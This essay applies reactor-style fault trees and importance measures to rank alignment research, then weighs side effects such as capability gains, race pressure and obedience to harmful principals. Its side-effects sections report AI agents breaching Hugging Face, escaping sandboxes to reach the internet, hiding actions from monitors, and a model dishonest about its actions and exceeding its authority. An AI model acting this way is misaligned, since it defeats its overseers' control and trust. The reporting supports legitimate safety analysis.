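# When successful alignment research raises other AI risks: side effects and how to count them

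## How risk models rank alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something else. Capability research aims to make systems solve harder problems, work longer without help, or do the same job at lower cost. These labels describe researchers' aims, and one result can serve both aims. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably lowers the chance that it does something nobody asked for. It also makes the chatbot a better product, which may attract more users and push rival companies to release their own sooner.

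People who fund alignment research because they fear a catastrophe want to know how much each project lowers the chance of one. Safety engineers in other industries have for decades ranked safety work by how much it affects total risk, and funders could use the same method. In its simplest form, the method scores a project by how much total risk depends on the one probability the researchers hope to lower, and leaves out anything else the project changes.

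Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shows why that omission could matter. The technique trains an AI model towards outputs that people rate highly, which is useful because people find good behaviour easier to recognise than to define. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people compare outputs, for example by marking the better of two chatbot replies to the same request. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments so that it can predict how people would rate new replies. Finally, they adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, so that its replies score well with the reward model.

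Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, became popular through work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. By 2023 the makers of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat were all using it. It has known weaknesses as an alignment technique. Because the training signal is human approval, a model can learn to give answers that please raters but are wrong. Casper and colleagues discuss RLHF as both an alignment strategy and an engineering tool, and want researchers to examine how the two roles relate.

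### How a fault tree works

A risk model calculates the probability of a specified catastrophe from the probabilities of other events, which are joined by AND and OR. Engineers often draw one as a fault tree, with the catastrophe, called the top event, at the top. Below it the analyst writes the events that would cause it, then the causes of those events, stopping at basic events, which are simple enough to estimate directly. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if every event below it happens, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019), in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*, work through a tree for a railway level crossing in Morocco, whose sixteen basic events include failed alarms, failed lights, a program error and human mistakes.

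Each basic event has a probability, and each such probability is a parameter of the risk model. (Machine-learning engineers also use "parameter" for the billions of numbers inside a neural network, which are something else entirely.) If the events are independent, so that one happening makes another neither more nor less likely, two formulas carry the probabilities up the tree:

P(A AND B) = P(A) × P(B)

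P(A OR B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR formula calculates the probability that at least one of A and B happens by subtracting the probability that neither happens from 1. Suppose an alarm and a warning light fail independently, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Both fail with probability 0.02, and at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.3, because it double-counts the case where both fail.

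### From reactors to AI

Fault trees are one tool of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. The method became prominent in the American space programme during the Apollo years and later spread to nuclear power, chemical plants and waste management (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, turned to the method in 1975, when it published the Reactor Safety Study, its first systematic attempt to estimate accident probabilities. Until then, it had written its rules mainly from experience, test results and expert judgment, according to the agency's own account, reproduced in *3.0 PRA*, a chapter of a University of Idaho online textbook.

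Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the approach to general-purpose AI. Their assessors start from features of a system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can reach, and trace how those features could lead to harm in society. They estimate how likely and how severe each pathway is, record the evidence and assumptions, and collect the results in a risk report card. Because AI has little failure history, assessors choose a probability band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of the single probability used for reactors. They also need more than a reactor's fixed fault tree, since an AI system can fail in ways that nobody included in the tree.

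In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a December 2025 review of the field, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues define risk modelling as two tasks done together: building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. A fault tree can represent the scenarios in its branches and their likelihoods in its parameters. They find that most published estimates for AI measure only what a system can do, which is an input to a risk model rather than an estimate of risk. They judge AI risk modelling to be still in its infancy. A funder who wanted to rank alignment projects this way today would probably have to build much of the model first.

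### A small invented model

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with six parameters. The numbers below are invented and are not a forecast. The catastrophe is loss of control over AI, which can happen only if developers reach a dangerous level of capability (c = 0.5) and the resulting systems come into wide use (d = 0.6).

Given both conditions, either of two routes is enough to cause catastrophe. In the misalignment route, the system is misaligned (m = 0.2) and human oversight misses it (o = 0.3). In the race-pressure route, a developer cuts safety checks because a competitor may get ahead (r = 0.2), and a flaw that those checks would have caught causes loss of control (x = 0.1).

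Written as a formula, with R for the probability of catastrophe:

R = c × d × [1 − (1 − m×o)(1 − r×x)]

The misalignment route has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the race route 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At least one of them occurs with probability 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.0788. Multiplying by c × d = 0.3 gives R = 0.02364, or about 2.4 per cent.

The model also treats all six events as independent, a simplification that *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (Xiao and Chen, 2024) describes as typical of traditional fault trees. This assumption is not very realistic for AI, because a developer who reduces checks to win a race may well reduce oversight too.

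### Two ways to score a parameter

An importance measure is a number that expresses how much one part of a system matters to total risk. Reactor analysts most often use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, which both appear in the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013).

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of total risk that would vanish if one parameter fell to zero and the rest stayed fixed. For a parameter p,

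FV(p) = 1 − R(with p = 0) / R

If misalignment (m) never happened, only the race route would remain, and total risk would be 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. FV(m) is therefore 1 − 0.006/0.02364, or about 0.75, which means perfect alignment would remove about three quarters of the risk in this invented world.

Risk achievement worth runs in the opposite direction. It is the number of times larger that total risk would be if one parameter rose to 1 and the rest stayed fixed:

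RAW(p) = R(with p = 1) / R

If m = 1, every system that reached wide use would be misaligned, and the misalignment route would have probability 0.3. Total risk would be 0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.0942, or 3.98 times the baseline. This ratio is the risk achievement worth, which analysts can also state as a difference, according to the NRC glossary.

The same two calculations for every parameter give:

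| Parameter | Value | R if it fell to 0 | Fussell-Vesely | R if it rose to 1 | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, dangerous capability reached | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.04728 | 2.0 |
| d, wide deployment | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.0394 | 1.67 |
| m, system misaligned | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.75 | 0.0942 | 3.98 |
| o, oversight misses it | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.75 | 0.0648 | 2.74 |
| r, race pressure cuts checks | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.0462 | 1.95 |
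| x, uncaught flaw causes loss of control | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.0744 | 3.15 |

The Fussell-Vesely scores add up to almost 4 because they overlap, so they can't be read as shares of the total risk. Each route needs several events at once, and removing any one of them blocks it, so the same risk counts toward each event's score. This is why m and o have the same score. Events c and d score 1 because both routes need dangerous capability and wide deployment.

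Risk achievement worth separates parameters that Fussell-Vesely leaves tied. Each parameter enters the formula for R only once, so R changes in a straight line as that parameter moves, and the two scores obey a simple relation:

RAW(p) = 1 + FV(p) × (1 − p) / p

The factor (1 − p)/p is larger for parameters that are low today, because they have more room to rise. This explains the odd position of x. Eliminating x would remove only 24 per cent of the risk, but at 0.1 it is the smallest number in the model, and the total risk would more than triple if every uncaught flaw led to loss of control.

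Other sources define Fussell-Vesely slightly differently, using minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the catastrophe. The invented model has two: c, d, m and o together, and c, d, r and x together. The analyst divides the probability of the cut sets that contain m by total risk, which gives 0.018/0.02364, or 0.76, compared with the 0.75 above. The gap comes from the rare case in which both routes occur. The cut-set version counts that case toward m, although removing misalignment would not have prevented the catastrophe. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, reserve the name Fussell-Vesely for the cut-set version and call the set-to-zero version fractional contribution. They recommend setting to zero when the purpose is to set priorities, because the result has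 a clear meaning as the share of risk that a perfect fix would remove.

### From scores to a funding list

Ranking work by such scores has a long history in reactor safety. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the NRC, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth to find the improvements that would most reduce risk. It compares risk today with risk if a feature worked perfectly. As a ratio, it ranks parameters in the same order as the set-to-zero version of Fussell-Vesely. A separate measure, risk achievement worth, was for finding the features that most need upkeep. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) proposed using such scores to set priorities in refitting, inspection and general risk management.

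A funder of AI safety work could do the same. She would first assign each proposal to its target parameter, the one it is meant to lower. A better version of RLHF goes under m. A tool that helps people notice when a system is hiding something goes under o. An agreement between companies to keep minimum checks before release goes under r, and a containment method that limits the damage from undetected flaws goes under x. Few alignment proposals would target c or d, so the perfect scores of those two parameters would have little effect on her ranking.

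She would then sort the list by Fussell-Vesely. The proposals under m and o come first at 0.75, followed by those under r and x at 0.24. If she broke ties by risk achievement worth, RLHF would rank above the monitoring tool, 3.98 to 2.74. She could also use risk achievement worth to decide which existing work to keep funding. On these numbers, risk would rise most if the safeguard now holding m down to 0.2 failed completely.

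A more careful funder would account for how much each project is likely to change its target parameter. R is linear in each parameter, so the share of total risk a project removes is the Fussell-Vesely score multiplied by the fraction of the parameter it removes. A project that cuts m by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, removes about 19 per cent of total risk and brings R down to 0.01923. Halving r removes about 12 per cent. The RLHF project still ranks higher, but it would rank lower if it cut m by only a tenth. Dividing by cost would give the risk removed per dollar.

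The scores also go out of date as the work succeeds. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear regulator, point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that changing a component's reliability also changes the importance measures. If research halved m to 0.1, its Fussell-Vesely score would fall from 0.75 to about 0.60, while the scores of r and x would rise from 0.24 to about 0.39. A funder can keep the scores current by recalculating them after each round of grants.

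### What the ranking holds fixed

Reactor safety specialists have long had reservations about this use of importance scores. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to judge each option by its effect on a total, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor core. It accepted importance scores where that effect is hard to calculate. It also called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely score exceeded 0.1, and all six parameters of the invented model would exceed that threshold. Analysts also usually score components one at a time, which is more awkward for a funder because a single decision may affect a group of them.

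When a plant operator wants to change the terms on which it runs a reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers the change's total effect on risk. Under the NRC's guide to such changes, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the operator estimates how much the change would raise or lower overall accident frequencies. The guide also warns operators to check for harmful effects that the estimates leave out, such as extra burden on control room staff.

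The funding list above includes no such check. Each score in it comes from changing one parameter while holding the other five fixed. The invented model is also what reliability engineers call coherent, which Ahmad and colleagues explain as meaning that further failures never make the whole system less likely to fail. Lowering one parameter in such a model, with the others fixed, therefore cannot raise total risk. So this kind of ranking can never score a successful alignment project as harmful, even if the project raises risks outside its target.

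The ranking assumes that lowering m leaves c, d, o, r and x unchanged. For a pump in a reactor, the equivalent assumption is often a reasonable approximation, since a more reliable pump does not usually lead a utility to build more reactors. But an alignment technique changes a product that companies sell and compete over, and if it also raises some of the other variables, total risk can rise even as m falls.

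## What a successful technique changes besides the risk it targets

Suppose a new training technique halves the chance that a system is misaligned, so that m falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If nothing else in the invented model changes, the misalignment route falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and total risk falls from 0.02364 to 0.01482. Someone ranking projects by target parameter would credit this one with the 37 per cent fall in total risk and count no other effects.

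Any change that the same research causes in another parameter is a side effect, whether harmful or helpful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote *Safeguarding the safeguards* for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, and listed harmful side effects the work could have. They warned that it might speed up capabilities more than safeguards, or leave people wrongly confident that AI is safe. It might also make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else, or serve someone who controls an AI and means harm. They ranked these problems roughly by expected damage but didn't try to measure them. They expected funders to contain the problems well enough for alignment work to remain highly beneficial.

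### More capable models

Alignment work can raise c, the chance that developers reach a dangerous level of capability, most obviously by bringing them more money. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. RLHF made it more useful, so users may have been more willing to pay for it, which would leave OpenAI with more to spend on training the next model. A more useful model can also help engineers build its successor.

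Findings from safety research can also help make AI more capable. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to learn how it produces its answers, partly so that they can catch deception. One group that increased the amount of text a model can process at once wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such spillovers add much, because so many people are already working directly on capabilities. They also worry that researchers who mainly want better capabilities can describe their work as safety research, and that funders with broadly worded programmes may struggle to tell the difference.

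Misbehaving models can also halt training, which happened twice at OpenAI in 2026. In July, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. There were also early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

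In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

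Both times, OpenAI made further training depend on better safeguards, so a technique that supplied them sooner would probably have let capabilities advance sooner. The delays were short, though. The September repairs also involved software, networks and monitoring, so better alignment alone might not have ended that pause. OpenAI has also said that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" while it looks for solutions to alignment and monitoring, so finding them would give it less reason to delay scaling.

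In the running example, the technique raises c from 0.5 to 0.55, and total risk rises from 0.01482 to 0.01630. Both routes to catastrophe need dangerous capability, so a 10 per cent increase in c adds 10 per cent to the risk whatever the other values are. Experiments can test whether a particular technique makes models more capable.

### Wider deployment

Alignment work can also raise d, the chance that a system comes into wide use. A developer that thinks a system is less risky will feel comfortable using it for more things. Guest and colleagues also mention that several governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable in some settings. Interpretability research could help companies meet those rules and sell AI in those settings.

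Poor alignment recently led OpenAI to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But in internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also did worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

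OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting back to users (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT, so a technique that fixed these faults would probably have given the model a very large number of users within weeks.

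Even then, total risk might not have risen. The repaired model would have been more honest and less likely to exceed its instructions, and some people would have used it in place of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already begun to roll out. The company also said it would now work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be more capable still, so the faults may have delayed wider use rather than prevented it. A single shelved release is weak evidence of how far d would move.

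A release raises total risk only if the developer accepts a danger that society would not. When a system is badly misaligned, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. When a system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and an accident is unlikely. Guest and colleagues call the range between these extremes the "dangerous valley". In this range, the developer may expect to gain from a release that leaves society worse off, since it collects much of the profit and bears only part of the damage. An alignment technique that improves a system only enough to reach this range can make a large accident more likely. The argument assumes that the developer judges the risk fairly well. A developer that overestimates how safe its system is could release a dangerous one by mistake.

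In the running example, easier deployment raises d from 0.6 to 0.75. This raises total risk to 0.02038, still 14 per cent below its original level.

### Sharper competition

A better product puts pressure on rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products. Guest and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how one useful system can lead other companies to spend more on AI. The episode is weaker evidence about race pressure (r), because Alphabet could have sped up without cutting any safety checks, and RLHF was only one reason for ChatGPT's success.

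Alignment has since become a selling point. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". If customers choose products partly for how well the products follow instructions, an advance in alignment gives competitors something new to catch up with.

Better safeguards can also let one company keep going while another stops. While OpenAI was slowing down in August 2026, its rival Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing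 down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". These reports suggest why one of the companies might be tempted to drop a safety check, but they don't show that either did.

Competition could weaken oversight too. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if researchers solved alignment, companies would face extreme pressure to give AI more autonomy and would take people out of decisions once those people no longer added anything. The better a system follows instructions, the more a human check looks like wasted time. In the invented model, removing these checks would raise o, the chance that oversight misses a misaligned system, but the running example leaves o at 0.3.

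It does raise r, from 0.2 to 0.3. The race route rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and total risk reaches 0.02438, 3 per cent above the baseline.

| Change, added to those above it | Total risk R | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02364 | |
| m falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.01482 | 37% lower |
| c rises from 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.01630 | 31% lower |
| d rises from 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.02038 | 14% lower |
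| r rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.02438 | 3% higher |

The technique worked exactly as its inventors hoped, but the risk of catastrophe still rose slightly. The sizes of the three increases are invented, so we can't use the 3 per cent figure to predict what a real technique would do.

The technique's success also makes the increase in r add more to total risk, about 20 per cent compared with about 12 per cent if m had stayed at 0.2.

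Parameters c and d already ranked highest by importance, each with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, but the funder had no estimate of how much this project would change them. She had filed it under m alone, so she had nowhere to record that it also affects c, d and r. She needs an estimate for every parameter the research might change, including those it improves.

### Obedience to the people in control

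The invented model includes only loss of control, but people can also cause a catastrophe with an AI system that does exactly what they want. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows, usually its developer. A totalitarian government could use AI systems aligned to it for mass surveillance and to entrench its power. Better alignment would make the systems more helpful to such a government and remove a reason for caution, since an unreliable system is dangerous to the people who run it.

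Alignment usually reduces misuse by ordinary users. A chatbot that follows its developer's intentions is more likely to refuse when a stranger asks how to make a biological weapon. But this depends on what the developer trains for. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the earlier version, which OpenAI didn't plan to release, suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names.

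Access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, also matters because anyone who has them can retrain the model to follow a new principal. Guest and colleagues report that in 2023, removing most of a language model's safety features by retraining took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the alignment community is unintentionally building tools for censorship. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Whoever controls the model can filter its training data, reward it for approved answers, or add hidden instructions and output filters once it is in use. To separate misuse from ordinary moderation, Ball and Hackemann look for uses that violate internationally recognised human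 rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

The paper's examples are mostly from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The paper also discusses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions.

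These cases show that people in power already use alignment methods to control information. They are weaker evidence that further research would make the problem much worse, because lists of forbidden topics and hidden instructions are easy to write and require little new research. Still, some of the changes to Grok also led it to praise Hitler, and a more precise technique might have given its owner the politics he wanted without that side effect.

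Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. They also consider the objection that courts and laws in liberal democracies prevent the worst abuses. They answer that this protection depends on a strong rule of law, and that in the United States the constitutional right to free speech might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model. They want alignment research to continue because they consider it essential for preventing serious harm, but they ask for outside audits, tests that reveal censorship, and competition between many models.

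To count this danger, a funder would have to add a branch to the fault tree in which the system obeys a principal who wants to cause a catastrophe. This branch would require that the system is not misaligned, which has probability 1 − m, so lowering m would make the branch more likely. The tree would no longer be coherent in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, and even a ranking based on m alone could in principle score an alignment project as harmful.

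### Side effects that lower risk

A model that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to safety researchers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI's agents found software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company then fixed these weaknesses, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, which helped other organisations too. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. In the invented model, such help would lower o if it improved monitoring, or x if it limited the damage an undetected flaw could do.

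This evidence is mostly OpenAI's own account, and finding flaws takes skill as well as obedience, so outside checks still matter. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

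Alignment research can also give people clearer evidence of the problems that remain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, so they paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. Tests like these lower d when they keep an unsafe system out of wide use, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. Some research is done mainly to provide such evidence. Guest and colleagues single out work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study the failure. They think this work might reduce risk a good deal without making products much more useful.

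A technique that improves behaviour without improving the tests can have the opposite effect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) was so plainly misaligned that it drew wide public attention to the problem. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make it behave better, but that the world may have been better off without the fix. The chatbot did little harm, and the same fix might not have worked on more capable systems. A well-behaved Bing could have persuaded people that the problem was under control.

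Developers who take safety seriously may gain from alignment research as well. Jain described a trade-off in training GPT-6.1 Astra: the model has to stay within its authority without giving up when a task gets difficult. The performance a model loses because of a safety technique is called an alignment tax. A technique with a lower tax would let a careful developer keep its standards without falling so far behind. Cheaper monitoring would also help, since OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Either improvement could lower r. But rivals might adopt it too and use the savings to move faster, so it is hard to know in advance whether r will rise or fall.

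Even a modest helpful effect could change the result of the running example. If the technique also improved monitoring enough to lower o from 0.3 to 0.25, total risk would be 0.02238 instead of 0.02438. That is about 5 per cent below the baseline, even with c, d and r at their higher values.

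## Measuring whether an alignment technique also raises capability

In the running example, we assumed that the new technique raised c, the chance that developers reach a dangerous level of capability, from 0.5 to 0.55. A funder can sometimes replace this assumption with evidence, because researchers can train the same model with and without a technique and compare the results.

### How the test works

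A researcher applies the technique to one of two copies of a model, then gives both copies two sets of tests. The first set measures the safety goal, such as how often the model lies under pressure, and the second measures general capability, such as how many maths problems the model solves. Since the copies started out identical, the technique is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance.

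Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask safety researchers to report a technique's effects on both safety and general capability. On their plot of the two, a technique that improves only safety moves a model along the safety axis, while one that improves both moves it diagonally. They call the added capability a "capabilities externality" and consider its effect on risk mixed, because a more intelligent model might avoid more accidents but could also do more harm.

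They also plot real image classifiers by accuracy and by how well they detect anomalies (inputs unlike the ones they normally handle). More accurate classifiers usually detect anomalies better, so developers would get some of this safety benefit anyway as accuracy improved. A method that only moves a classifier along that trend makes it no safer than it would have become by default. But a method can also improve detection with little change in accuracy, so a safety gain doesn't have to come with a capability gain.

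### Three meanings of capability

People use "capability" for at least three things, and a technique can change one without changing the others. Best ability is what a model can do when a skilled user gives it worked examples in the prompt and many attempts at each task. Ease of use is how much of that ability an ordinary person gets from a plain request. Research speed is how much the model helps people or other AI systems build more capable AI.

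An example from OpenAI's work on GPT-3 shows the difference between what a model can do at its best and how easy it is to use. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a list of assignments is a plausible continuation. After RLHF, the model wrote the story. GPT-3 could often do such tasks without RLHF, but only for users who knew how to word the prompt.

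Each meaning of capability affects the risk model differently. Best ability affects c, because determined users will find the limit of what a model can do. Ease of use mainly affects d, the chance of wide deployment, because it brings in customers without the patience for careful prompting. Research speed also affects c, but through later models. It can raise race pressure (r) too, since a company whose models help build their successors may increase its lead over rivals.

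A researcher can measure a model's best ability by giving it many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. She can measure ease of use by allowing one attempt at a plainly worded request. Research speed is harder to measure because the model has to do research or help someone else do it.

### What RLHF did to early language models

The French story comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then applied RLHF using the rankings, and called the result InstructGPT.

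The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the examples must have drawn out ability that GPT-3 already had. At least part of RLHF's benefit was therefore that it made existing ability easier to use.

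InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. In tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text when users asked it to be respectful. But it also obeyed harmful requests better, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when users asked for toxic text.

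RLHF also lowered the model's scores on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of common-sense reasoning, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this alignment tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then overtook GPT-3 on common-sense reasoning but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation.

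Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The contractors preferred the answers of even a 1.3-billion-weight version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

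*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic tried RLHF on models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion weights. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The team trained its models on both kinds of judgment, then tested them on general knowledge, reasoning and language.

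RLHF made small models worse at a wide range of tasks, but it improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, these large models did about as well with RLHF as without it, which again suggests that RLHF made existing ability easier to reach. Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who worked only with small models could draw the wrong conclusions. They also noted that crowdworkers had given their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-weight models, which may have favoured the large models.

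Programming gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with extra training in Python, using feedback that included almost no code. The largest model then solved more programming problems, whether it had one attempt or 100. These gains were modest, and they are not clear evidence that RLHF raised the model's best ability, because the model before RLHF did slightly better still when the researchers put a couple of code examples in its prompt.

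OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after, but scores on individual exams changed much more. A chemistry olympiad score rose from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent, while the SAT maths score fell from 91.4 to 86.2. Some of these changes may be chance, because a single exam has few questions. OpenAI left out written answers because RLHF probably made the model better at following the instructions for producing them. The average therefore reflects the model's best ability more than its ease of use.

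The three experiments suggest that RLHF made large models much easier to use but barely changed the best they could do. A funder who believed this might reset c to 0.5 in the running example and keep the other changes (m = 0.1, d = 0.75, r = 0.3). Total risk would then be 0.02216, about 6 per cent below the baseline instead of 3 per cent above it. The project would raise total risk only if c rose above about 0.533.

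She would still need a reason to think c stays below that level. None of these tests measures research speed or the extra training money that a more useful product brings in.

### When the alignment tax is negative

The alignment tax is negative when a technique improves performance, as RLHF did for Anthropic's larger models. This can help safety, because developers then have a selfish reason to use the technique. Bai and colleagues thought there was little reason to deploy a model without RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues feared that a high tax would tempt companies to use more capable but less aligned models. On this view, a low or negative tax lowers m across the industry, including at companies that care little about safety.

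Hendrycks and Mazeika are more suspicious of techniques that work this way. People prefer smarter models, so training a model on what people prefer in everyday tasks can make it more intelligent. They suggest training on more lasting human values instead, which should add less general capability.

Both arguments can be right. A technique that makes a better product spreads to more developers, which lowers m, but the better product may also raise d. To judge RLHF, a funder would need to know how many developers would otherwise have released badly aligned models and how many would have released nothing. The tests above can't measure this, because they compare models rather than companies' decisions.

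A technique can also make a model's abilities easier to use while reducing the best it can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with reinforcement learning. During the second stage, the model solved more problems when it had one attempt at each but fewer when it had 32. It apparently became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often and stopped solving some that it had solved only occasionally.

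In the same experiments, training on worked solutions lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, whereas reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. These models were learning maths rather than safe behaviour, so the figures aren't an alignment tax. But alignment researchers use both methods, and their choice between them could affect how much general ability a model loses.

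### Safety tests that follow capability

The comparisons so far have held the starting model fixed, but developers often announce safety progress by showing that a new model scores better than an old one on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such scores mostly reflect general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

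They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then combined the 12 rescaled scores, z, into one:

Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

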